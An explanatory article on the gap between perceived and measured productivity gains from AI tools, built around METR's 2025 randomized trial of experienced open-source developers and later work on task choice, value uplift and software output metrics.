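# Perceived and measured productivity gains from AI in expert work

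## What perceived and measured gains are

Experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, in a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Afterwards, the same developers estimated that the tools had cut their time by 20%.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran that trial in the first half of 2025. The tools were chat assistants and code editors built on large language models, which write text and program code on request. Similar tools are now common in other skilled work, and claims about how much time they save have multiplied. Some of those claims are based on what users believe and others on a comparison of recorded work. Writers tend to call both "productivity gains", which hides the difference seen among the METR developers.

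### Perceived gain, measured gain and perception gap

A perceived gain is the effect that a person believes AI has on speed or output. People can forecast it before the work or estimate it afterwards. The METR developers did both. Before each task, they wrote down how long they expected to need with and without AI, and on average they forecast a saving of 24%. The 20% figure comes from a survey they filled in at the end.

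A measured gain is the effect that a researcher finds by comparing recorded work done with and without AI. It can be negative, as it was in this trial. The effect counts as measured even though the developers timed themselves. They reported how many minutes each task took, which a person can know, and the researchers calculated the effect of AI by comparing tasks. In the final survey, the developers had to judge that effect directly.

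The perception gap is the difference between the perceived and the measured gain for the same people, the same work and the same quantity. If engineers at one company say that AI has doubled their productivity, and a trial at another company finds that tasks take 10% less time, the trial doesn't show that the engineers are wrong. They may do different work, or they may mean something other than minutes per task. For this reason, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, warns against treating perceived gains and observed performance as interchangeable. Few studies meet all three conditions. METR (2026), reporting in May on a survey of 349 technical workers, knew of only one study, its own, that had collected survey answers and field-experiment results on the same people and the same metric.

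Perceived gains can be higher or lower than measured gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the METR result with another programming trial, in which participants estimated their gain at about 35% but gained more.

### The counterfactual

To know how much time AI saved on a task, a person needs to know how long the task took with AI and how long it would have taken the same person without it. The second duration is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under the other condition, so nobody observes it. A developer who has just fixed a bug with AI already knows the fix, so doing the job again by hand would only show her how long it takes to repeat the solution.

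An estimate of time saved therefore compares the time work took with AI to the hypothetical time it would have taken without it. Better time sheets make only the first figure more exact. In its survey, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. METR cautions that there are reasons to be sceptical of answers to such questions.

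A researcher also cannot work out how long a task would have taken without AI just by comparing tasks that people did with AI to tasks they did without it. A lawyer might use a chatbot for routine letters and write the difficult ones herself. Her AI-assisted letters would then take less time on average even if the chatbot saved her no time, because routine letters are quicker to write.

A randomized trial deals with this by randomly choosing which tasks, or which people, may use AI. The METR developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for nearly every task. Over many tasks, random assignment tends to make the two groups alike in difficulty and in everything else that might affect the time, including things no one recorded. The average time in the group without AI can then serve as an estimate of how long the other group's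 tasks would have taken if AI had not been allowed.

A trial of this kind estimates AI's average effect, not its effect on any single task. It needs many tasks per person to show much about an individual worker. Random assignment determined only whether developers were allowed to use AI, so they could choose not to use it even when it was allowed.

Chance can still put more of the hard tasks in one group, and this matters more when there are fewer tasks. Researchers express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the trial. In a February update on its research, METR (2026) gives an interval from +2% to +39% for the 19% slowdown. A trivial slowdown therefore fits the data about as well as a severe one, and a saving of 20% fits very badly.

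The interval is slightly lopsided around 19% because Becker and colleagues worked with the logarithms of the times. They went 1.96 standard errors above and below their estimate on that scale (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), then converted the two ends back into percentages. Such an interval accounts only for chance error, so it would be no wider if developers had timed themselves carelessly in just one condition, or if the keenest AI users had refused to take part.

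### Converting between percentages and multipliers

Becker and colleagues define their result as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus one. This is the time change. Minus means faster and plus means slower. Surveys more often ask for a speed multiplier, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it, so that 2x means half the time. With the time change written as a decimal, the conversions are:

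speed multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 + time change)

time change = (1 ÷ speed multiplier) − 1

The developers' forecast of −24% is 1 ÷ 0.76, or 1.32x. Their post-hoc estimate of −20% is 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25x, and the measured +19% is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x.

| Time change | Speed multiplier | Change in work done per hour | A 120-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −75% | 4x | +300% | 30 minutes |
| −50% | 2x | +100% | 60 minutes |
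| −24% (forecast) | 1.32x | +32% | 91 minutes |
| −20% (post-hoc estimate) | 1.25x | +25% | 96 minutes |
| 0% | 1x | 0% | 120 minutes |
| +19% (measured) | 0.84x | −16% | 143 minutes |
| +100% | 0.5x | −50% | 240 minutes |

Large speedup multipliers differ less in time saved than they seem to. On a two-hour task, going from 2x to 4x saves another 30 minutes, and going from 4x to 10x saves only 18 more.

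Averages can mislead even more. Suppose that AI halves one worker's time and doubles another's. The mean of their multipliers (2x and 0.5x) is 1.25x, which looks like a gain, but the mean of their time changes (−50% and +100%) is +25%, which looks like a loss. The geometric mean of the multipliers, the square root of their product, is 1x, or no change. The formula above therefore does not generally convert an average multiplier into the average time change. Becker and colleagues faced a similar problem when they asked outside experts to predict the trial's result as a multiplier and then converted the answers into time changes. They note that an expert's best guess at a ratio need not be the reciprocal of their best guess at the inverse ratio.

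### One task worked through

If a task takes 120 minutes without AI, close to the two-hour average in the METR trial, it would take about 96 minutes with AI by the developers' own estimate and about 143 minutes at the measured rate. The 47-minute difference is 39% of the original 120 minutes, so the perception gap is 39 percentage points, from an estimated change of −20% to a measured change of +19%.

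Percentage points are the right unit because both percentages refer to the same 120 minutes. The real duration was 49% longer than the 96 minutes the developers believed it to be, and that figure is accurate too, but it sounds more dramatic. At the two ends of the confidence interval for the true effect, the gap would be 22 or 59 points, before allowing for chance in the developers' answers.

A developer who tracked her time would know that she had spent 143 minutes. To still believe that AI had saved her 20%, she would have to think the task would have taken 179 minutes without it, about an hour longer than it really would have. The perceived gain alone does not show whether a developer lost track of the time she spent or misjudged how long the task would have taken without AI.

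*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* puts the same gap at 43 points, measured from the forecast of −24%. METR rounds it to 40 in its survey report. The choice between forecast and post-hoc estimate matters because a forecast can only show how well people predict, whereas a post-hoc estimate shows how well they judge work they have already done.

### What "speedup" can mean

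The word "speedup" needs checking in each document, because a plus sign in front of a METR figure can mean faster or slower work. Becker and colleagues use "speedup" for a percentage reduction in time, and admit in a footnote that this is loose because the word properly refers to a rate. In its February update, METR reports a "speedup of -18%" for ten of the original developers who also took part in a later study. The minus sign means less time, so the estimate points to faster work, though a reader could easily take it for a slowdown. In a May note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) divides the old time by the new and writes the result as a percentage, so work that falls from eight hours to six has an uplift of +33%. On the time-change scale, the same improvement is −25%.

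People introduce further errors when they repeat these figures. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that turned the −18% into an "18% productivity boost", mainly because METR considers the underlying data unreliable. The posts also get the arithmetic wrong, since 18% less time per task would mean 22% more work per hour. "50% faster" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a task takes half the time, which is a 2x speedup, or that a person does 50% more work per hour, which is 1.5x and saves only a third of the time. The surest way to check such a claim is to restate it as two durations, one with AI and one without. If the source doesn't give enough information to do that, its figure isn't safe to use in a comparison.

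### Who relies on these estimates

METR points out that people divide their working time according to the gain they perceive, since they don't know the real one. Becker and colleagues count over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown because the developers could have stopped using the tools at any time, and would have had reason to if they had noticed the slowdown. Users who underrate AI make the opposite mistake and keep doing by hand what a tool would do faster.

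Managers' beliefs about AI's gains can affect budgets, deadlines and staffing. A manager who trusts a perceived saving of 20% will plan 800 hours for work that would take 1,000 without AI. If the work actually takes 19% longer with AI, the team needs 1,190 hours. If the 20% saving is real but the manager refuses to buy the tool after reading about METR's developers, the team spends 200 hours it could have used for something else. Leaders' impressions of AI can also change how people work. *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a survey by the software company Atlassian in which 64% of leaders associated more AI use with better outcomes, and 41% of developers said they sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt others expected it.

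Forecasters of AI progress care about these gains for a different reason. If AI speeds up the people who build it, more capable systems will arrive sooner, and the builders' own estimates are among the few figures available. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an average estimate of 4x from staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but doubts its absolute size, partly because of METR's finding. Forecasts based on too high a figure will predict these systems too early, and forecasts based on too low a figure will lead governments and companies to think they have more time to prepare than they do.

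AI developers use such estimates to judge their own research speed, and some attach consequences to the result. Anthropic, for instance, has a threshold that it crosses if its overall pace of progress doubles. Kwa (2026) argues that individual Anthropic researchers have probably more than doubled their output already, but that the company's overall pace could still be below the threshold because progress also depends on computing power. Others at METR disagree with this analysis. A company that overestimates its acceleration may take expensive precautions too early, while one that underestimates it may cross the threshold without noticing.

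Outside risk assessors face the same two errors with less information. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued, partly based on a staff survey, that catastrophic risk from one of its models automating research was very low. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion on other evidence but found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, in part because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. They did not offer a correction factor, and a uniform discount would be a poor one. Discounting self-reported gains is cautious for a manager deciding whether to pay for a tool, but it could lead a risk assessor to miss a dangerous speedup in AI research.

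## METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

Many earlier experiments on AI coding tools gave programmers a small exercise that researchers had invented, such as writing a basic web server. Studies of real work counted lines of code or submitted changes, which an AI tool can increase without saving anyone time. Becker and colleagues wanted real tasks and a measure that AI couldn't inflate like this, so they had developers define the tasks before random assignment and compared how long the tasks took.

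### Developers, tasks and tools

METR recruited sixteen developers through professional networks, online forums and messages to active contributors to popular open-source projects. They typically had more than a decade of experience as software engineers. Each worked on a project they already knew well. On average, they had contributed to it for five years and made 1,500 changes. The projects averaged about ten years of age and 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. Maintainers of such projects set strict standards for new code, and the time for a task included the work needed to meet them.

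Each developer listed work they wanted to do anyway, mostly bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked them to split anything longer than two hours if they could, and the 246 tasks in the final data took two hours on average. Developers made their forecasts before METR flipped its simulated coin, so the forecasts couldn't depend on the outcome and METR could later use them to judge how hard each task was. The AI-allowed group ended up with 136 tasks and the AI-disallowed group with 110. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

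On AI-allowed tasks, developers chose their own tools, mostly Cursor Pro, a code editor in which a language model can complete code, answer questions or act as an agent that searches files, edits them and runs commands. The model was usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for Cursor subscriptions and gave each developer basic training in a half-hour call. Quentin Anthony, a participant who trains AI models for a living, stressed in Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR findings* that nobody had to use Cursor or Claude. On AI-disallowed tasks, METR banned all generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but allowed search engines.

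Participants submitted their finished code to the project, where another developer usually reviewed it. They made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported how many minutes they had actively worked before and after the review. Participants also typically recorded their screens, which let METR check both the reported times and the use of AI.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Hourly pay gives people a reason to take longer, but it applied to both conditions, so it would distort the comparison only if the incentive were stronger in one of them. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus for each finished task instead, but decided against it because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards to finish sooner.

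### Why the same data give +34% and +19%

Dividing the average time on AI-allowed tasks by the average time on the others gives the simplest estimate, that tasks took 34% longer with AI. The published figure is lower because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. Before the flips, developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, but it still makes the simple estimate overstate the slowdown.

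Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression, which estimates the effect of AI among tasks with the same forecast:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast for it without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. α is a baseline, δ reflects how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β is the average difference in log time when AI is allowed, so the time change is e^β − 1. A result of +19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174, and the interval from +2% to +39% implies a standard error of about 0.08.

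Including the forecasts in the regression also makes the estimate more precise. Some tasks take ten minutes and others four hours for reasons unrelated to AI, and the regression removes the part of that variation that developers predicted.

The difference in difficulty probably explains only part of the gap between 34% and 19%, since dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives about 1.22, or +22%. The use of logarithms may explain the rest, because a few very long tasks can raise an ordinary average a lot but have less influence on a log scale.

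The regression's figure equals the change in average time only if the unexplained part of a task's duration varies in the same way with and without AI. If AI made most tasks slightly quicker but a few of them far longer, the regression would describe a typical task fairly well but understate the total hours, which are what a manager pays for. But when Becker and colleagues ranked the trial's tasks in each group by duration, the AI-allowed task took longer at nearly every point in the ranking, so the slowdown wasn't confined to a few very long tasks.

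### What developers predicted

Developers predicted that tasks in the AI-allowed group would take an average of 87 minutes with AI and 116 without it. For tasks in the other group, they predicted 82 minutes with AI and 106 without it. Together, these figures give the forecast 24% reduction in completion time.

The post-hoc estimate of −20% comes from an exit survey in which each developer gave a single number for the whole trial, such as 2 if AI had made them twice as fast or 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow. METR averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks. Because this estimate is based on only sixteen overall impressions, while the earlier 24% figure is based on hundreds of specific predictions, the small drop from 24% to 20% is weak evidence that the developers learned anything from the experience.

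Developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 on AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 on the others, where 1 means that the two rise together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. But correlation does not measure whether forecasts are consistently too low or too high. If every AI-allowed task had taken exactly twice its forecast time, the correlation would still have been 1. Developers could therefore rank their tasks well and still get the direction of AI's effect wrong.

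The developers had some sense of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. The developers mainly erred by overestimating how much time AI would save overall. The economists and machine-learning experts whom METR consulted expected even larger savings.

### Where the time went

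METR had people watch 128 of the screen recordings, 143 hours in all, and label what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues discarded faulty recordings, cases of cheating and recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 74 tasks to analyse.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. These shares don't directly measure the slowdown, since AI also took over some of the typing and searching. They also come from a sample that leans towards short tasks, because METR labelled the shorter recordings first.

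Domenic Denicola, who took part as the maintainer of jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, published a more detailed account on his website, domenic.me. He completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed, in a little over 31 hours. When he reviewed his notes on the AI-allowed tasks, he found that he had lost a lot of time to missteps. On the others, he had just written code he understood well. AI made repetitive work more fun because he could treat it as a game of getting the agent to do everything, but he didn't think it made the work faster.

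### The likely causes

The first version of the paper, which Becker and colleagues released in July 2025, examined 20 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown. It found evidence that five contributed and evidence that six did not, while the evidence on the other nine was unclear. A later version added a tenth unclear feature, that heavy AI users may have been less willing to take part.

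Over-optimism, the first of the five factors, may explain why developers kept using the tools, but only the other four relate to why the tools slowed them down.

The developers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute. In the second half of the trial, they rated their experience with each type of task from 1 to 5, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they rated 4 or 5. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said an agent couldn't beat him in the specialised part of the code he maintained.

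The repositories were also large and complex. Developers said that agents made strange edits in unrelated parts of the code, which the developers then had to find and remove. The evidence that this affected the results is mostly such remarks, along with earlier experiments that had positive results but used smaller, newer programs.

AI output was often not good enough to use. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they spent time checking code that they then threw away. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid everything and solved it himself. 75% of developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

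The fifth cause is unwritten knowledge. An experienced maintainer knows why an odd-looking line has to stay to keep older software working, but a model given only the code lacks that information. Denicola's agent had plenty of examples of jsdom's tests in neighbouring folders and still didn't follow their conventions. He had to keep checking its work and rewriting his prompt, and even a prompt that produced several good tests in a row would eventually stop working.

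This evidence is only suggestive. The trial was too small for many comparisons between subgroups, and Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative. The causes also overlap. Someone with five years on a million-line project will have both deep familiarity and a lot of unwritten knowledge, and the trial can't separate their effects.

### Could the slowdown be chance?

The sample was small, at sixteen developers, and their results varied. By METR's estimates, twelve were slower with AI and four were faster. One of the four, Anthony, took 38% less time with AI, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). His project, GPT-NeoX, contributed only ten tasks, five with AI allowed and five with it disallowed. One or two unusually hard tasks in the disallowed group could produce a gain of that size, so his result is weak evidence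 that he used AI better than the others.

Denicola wondered whether the researchers had been unlucky. Two of his AI-allowed tasks each took more than four hours, when he had expected one to take 30 minutes and the other an hour. Perhaps both would have been even slower without AI. He decided against this explanation because he had overestimated some tasks and underestimated others, both with and without AI. For example, one bug fix without AI took 6 minutes instead of 20. Averaging across tasks reduces the effect of such errors.

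The confidence interval already allows for much of this variation. But it treats tasks as independent, and tasks by the same developer may be similar. Becker and colleagues got similar intervals when they accounted for this. When they used a method that resamples developers as well as tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. The original interval's lower end is +2%, so a slightly wider interval could include zero.

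The finding that AI slowed these developers down is therefore less secure than the finding that they overestimated its help. Even if AI had made no difference, their estimate of a 20% saving would be wrong. In a post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) draws the same distinction and expects overestimation to occur in more settings than the slowdown. METR considered making overestimation the headline but kept the slowdown, because it was confident in the measurement and because playing down the result would have misled readers if its own view of AI's abilities was too high.

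### Could the measurements be wrong?

Careless or biased time reports could in principle have produced the result. To test this, Becker and colleagues recalculated the effect from the length of the screen recordings. It came to +25%, against +24% from the reported times on the same tasks. They also varied other choices in the analysis:

| Analysis | Time change |
|---|---|
| Main regression | +19% |
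| Raw ratio of average times | +34% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR assigned by a different random method | +20% |
| Two opposite extreme assumptions about revision time for unreviewed code | +14% and +23% |
| Only developers who used similar editors in both conditions | +24% |
| Only developers who completed all their tasks, apart from any they dropped deliberately | +21% |
| Only developers who completed all their AI-disallowed tasks, with the same exception | +42% |

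All the estimates are positive, which makes it unlikely that one questionable choice produced the slowdown. But they come from the same people and largely the same tasks, so the result could still be due to chance. The jump to +42% also shows how much leaving out a few developers can change the estimate.

In *Are developers finally out of a job*, Recht (2025) found such robustness checks tedious and suggested that METR just release a file with columns for developer, condition and time. METR has since published the full dataset. Those three columns wouldn't have been enough to reproduce the main result, because the regression also uses the forecasts.

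Unfinished tasks could bias the comparison. If developers gave up on hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks would be easier, making work with AI look slower by comparison. Developers failed to complete seven AI-disallowed tasks and six AI-allowed ones. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard. They told METR that the AI rule didn't affect these decisions, and Becker and colleagues found no sign that it did when they reviewed the tasks.

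Developers breaking the rules is unlikely to explain the slowdown either. In the labelled recordings, developers used AI on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was disallowed, and used no AI except autocomplete on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. Both would normally shrink a difference between the two groups by making them more alike.

It is harder to know whether developers did more work on a task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code on AI-allowed tasks, relative to how long the task was forecast to take, although chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. Some said that AI had led them to make improvements they would otherwise have skipped. Developers who reported this extra work slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work caused the slowdown. But this evidence relies on self-reports, and Becker and colleagues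 leave the question open.

### Did the developers lack practice with Cursor?

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. In a July 2025 post about Becker and colleagues' trial, the programmer Simon Willison suggested that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect and that the developers were still learning to use them. He pointed out that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked faster with AI.

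The estimate that developers with the most Cursor experience saved roughly 25% of their time with AI hasn't held up well. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and when Becker and colleagues add his tasks to the most experienced group, its estimated saving falls to about zero. Developers with some earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as those with none. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference, which counts against the idea that a few weeks of practice would have eliminated the slowdown.

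Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors, also told Willison that more than 90% of the developers had experience prompting language models, which reviewers had considered the important skill before they knew the result. He added that developers in some earlier studies had no more experience with their tools and still worked faster. Rush also said that people who rely on AI for years may get worse at working without it. In future trials, AI would then seem to save more time even if nobody had become faster with it.

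Denicola worked at Google, where company policy kept him from using most outside AI tools in his job, but he did not use that as an excuse. He thought agent mode wasn't hard to learn, and that METR's short training plus some reading was enough. Rush concedes that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, and the trial has almost no data on users with that much experience.

### Did the trial change how developers worked?

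Participants knew that they were in a study of AI, and several said that this had sometimes led them to use it when it wasn't productive. In the exit survey, developers described their use as normal, experimental or as much as possible. One chart's caption reports a greater slowdown among developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible, but the paper's text reports no clear effect. With 16 people in three groups, the difference would have to be very large to be convincing. Overuse may well have accounted for some of the 19% slowdown.

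Anthony said that he had used AI about as much as usual and that the study was representative of his daily work. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain this. Some participants found work with AI less tiring, and a person can reasonably accept a slower method for that reason. The trial measured time, so its result wouldn't reflect a gain in comfort.

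In other respects, the setting was unusual. Developers told METR that their tasks were normal but smaller than much of their usual work, and the trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. It isn't obvious in which direction this shifts the result, because small, well-defined tasks are easier for both AI and experts. The trial also recorded developers' screens, and Denicola rarely got distracted because he knew that someone might watch. This helps keep distractions out of the measured times, but a developer who opens social media while an agent runs could lose more time in ordinary work than the trial suggests.

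### What the trial does not show

Becker and colleagues say their evidence doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, since the developers they studied were not typical, or that it fails to speed up work in other occupations, which they didn't study. They also don't claim that AI slowed these 16 developers on every task. They think their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

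They also don't rule out better results from using the same models differently. Cursor's normal features generated relatively little text per request. A system that made many attempts at a task and selected the best might have done better, and so might a model trained further on a particular repository.

The trial's most important limitation is now its age. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had only just appeared as a preview, and Denicola gave up on it after one try because of a networking problem. He worked on one task at a time and expected larger gains from running many agents in parallel, which the trial wasn't designed to measure.

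The models were already close to being more useful. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for several of these repositories, but it typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A model that reliably wrote documentation and tests and followed the style rules would remove some of the checking and cleaning that took up developers' time.

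By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, although its second trial couldn't reliably show by how much. The 19% slowdown in the first trial is therefore a poor guide to the effect of current tools, even for experienced developers on mature projects. The first trial also can't show whether developers now judge the effect better, because the tools and people's experience with them have both changed since its 16 participants gave their estimates.

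## Choosing what to measure

METR's trial timed tasks that the developers had chosen in advance. In ordinary jobs, people change what they do once AI makes some tasks easier. A programmer may say AI has doubled her output because she is counting projects she would never have started without it, while a researcher who times her on the kind of work she did two years ago may find no change. Both can be right because they are measuring different things.

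### Three measures of uplift

In its May 2026 note on task choice, METR distinguishes three possible meanings of "productivity gain". It defines "old tasks" as what a person would do on a typical day before AI was available, such as a workday in 2021, and "new tasks" as what the person does once AI is available, whether or not they use it for a particular task.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
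- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Value uplift is the worth of a person's total work with AI, divided by its worth without AI, when the person can rearrange tasks freely.

Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always fall in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

Uplift on old tasks is the lowest because it assumes that people keep their former mix of work. It leaves out the gains from task substitution, the shift of working time towards tasks that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks is the highest because it compares AI-assisted work with doing all the new tasks by hand. That comparison is unrealistic because, without AI, people would have skipped some of those tasks and spent the time on something more worthwhile.

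Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If they price last year's shopping basket at this year's prices, they miss what shoppers save by switching to goods that have become cheaper. METR takes its inequalities from cost-of-living theory and credits them to a 1924 work by Konüs.

### METR's two examples

In the first example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are code changes submitted for colleagues to review. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so she completes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but makes no difference to documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she completes four documents and eight pull requests.

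Her old tasks took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, so the uplift is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, so the uplift is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%.

To calculate value uplift, one also has to decide what the work is worth. METR supposes that:

value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests)

With this formula, each extra pull request adds less value than the one before unless the engineer also writes more documents. An even split of her time is the best choice whatever AI does to her speed, so she keeps to it. The value of her day rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%. Without AI, she would need about 11.3 hours to produce as much.

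In the second example, a document takes an hour and a pull request takes five hours without AI. With AI, both take an hour. The engineer again spends half her day on each, so her daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each. The work she used to do in a day would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8. The work she now does in a day would have taken 24 hours without AI. The value of her day rises from √3.2 (about 1.79) to 4.

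| Measure | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value uplift | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

In the second case, the engineer could truthfully report that AI makes her 1.7, 2.2 or 3 times as productive, or even 5 times if she were thinking only of pull requests.

The results depend on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If every pull request needed its own document, the engineer in the first example would complete 5⅓ of each, and all three measures would be +33%. If her employer valued a pull request and a document equally and didn't care about the mix, she would stop writing documents and complete 16 pull requests. Value uplift and uplift on new tasks would then both be +100%, while uplift on old tasks would still be +33%.

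### When the order fails

METR's ordering holds for people who divide their time to maximise some objective and who have accurate beliefs about how much AI speeds up each task. The second condition is a strong assumption, since the developers in METR's own study were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

Suppose AI halves the time documents take and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite. She moves two hours from documents to pull requests and ends the day with four documents and six pull requests. The uplift on her old tasks is +33%, as before. Her new tasks would have taken ten hours without AI, so the uplift on those is +25%. By METR's formula, the value of her day rises by 22%, less than either of the other measures. If she had kept splitting her time evenly, it would have risen by 41%.

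METR lists other reasons why the order might reverse in practice. People may use AI on tasks where it doesn't yet help because they expect to get better at using it or want to find out what it can do. Employers also find it hard to give staff an incentive to maximise real productivity. There is no standard way to divide a day's work into tasks, so two researchers could calculate different uplifts from the same day.

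### Cadillac tasks

AI coding agents can now complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a project that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saving suggests.

Imagine an analyst who has an agent build an interactive dashboard in an hour. She would never have built it by hand because it would have taken 40 hours, and it is as useful to her as two hours of her normal work. She spends the other seven hours of the day on work that AI doesn't affect. Without AI, the day's tasks would have taken 47 hours, so the uplift on her new tasks is 47 ÷ 8, or 5.9x. Their value equals nine hours of her normal work, so her value uplift is 9 ÷ 8, or about 1.1x. The uplift on her old tasks is 1x. If she tells a survey that AI did a week's work in an hour, she is right about the time,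 but her employer would be wrong to conclude that she now does the work of six people.

Estimates from chat logs have the same problem, because people bring a chatbot the tasks it speeds up most. The problem also makes the exact wording of a survey important. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* notes that the technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains in value of 1.4x to 2x. A trial that times a fixed list of tasks could neither confirm nor refute that.

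### From lines of code to releases

Many companies avoid asking people about value and count output instead. In software, they can count it at several stages. Programmers write lines of code and save them in batches called commits. They submit the commits as a pull request, which a colleague reviews and merges into the shared code. Eventually, the project packages the merged changes into a release that people can install.

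*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through all these stages. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. The table gives the estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

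| What they counted | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

A company could report a gain of 180% in commits or 30% in releases from the same tools, depending on which it measured. An economist told MIT Sloan that developers say they can do in minutes what used to take a day. That may well be true of the coding, even if the release comes out only slightly sooner.

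Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, merge and release what AI writes. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, and at a high value, one could easily replace the other. To see what 0.25 means, take a single stage in which code and review start at 1 and matter equally:

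output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If AI doubles the code and people review no more than before, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any weights, a low elasticity limits the output gain from faster coding alone.

The study wasn't randomized, and people may adopt a tool just when they have a lot to build. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The 30% could also understate the gain because it is based on releases, and a project that publishes an update every month will have twelve releases a year however much each one contains.

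App store data give some idea of whether people use the extra software. Across the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in their total use during the first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. Many of these may be Cadillac tasks, although good apps can also take time to gain users. The data don't cover software that companies build for internal use.

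### Completed work inside companies

The Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied companies instead of individual developers, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The data covered 300 million work events at more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton compared each company before and after it adopted AI.

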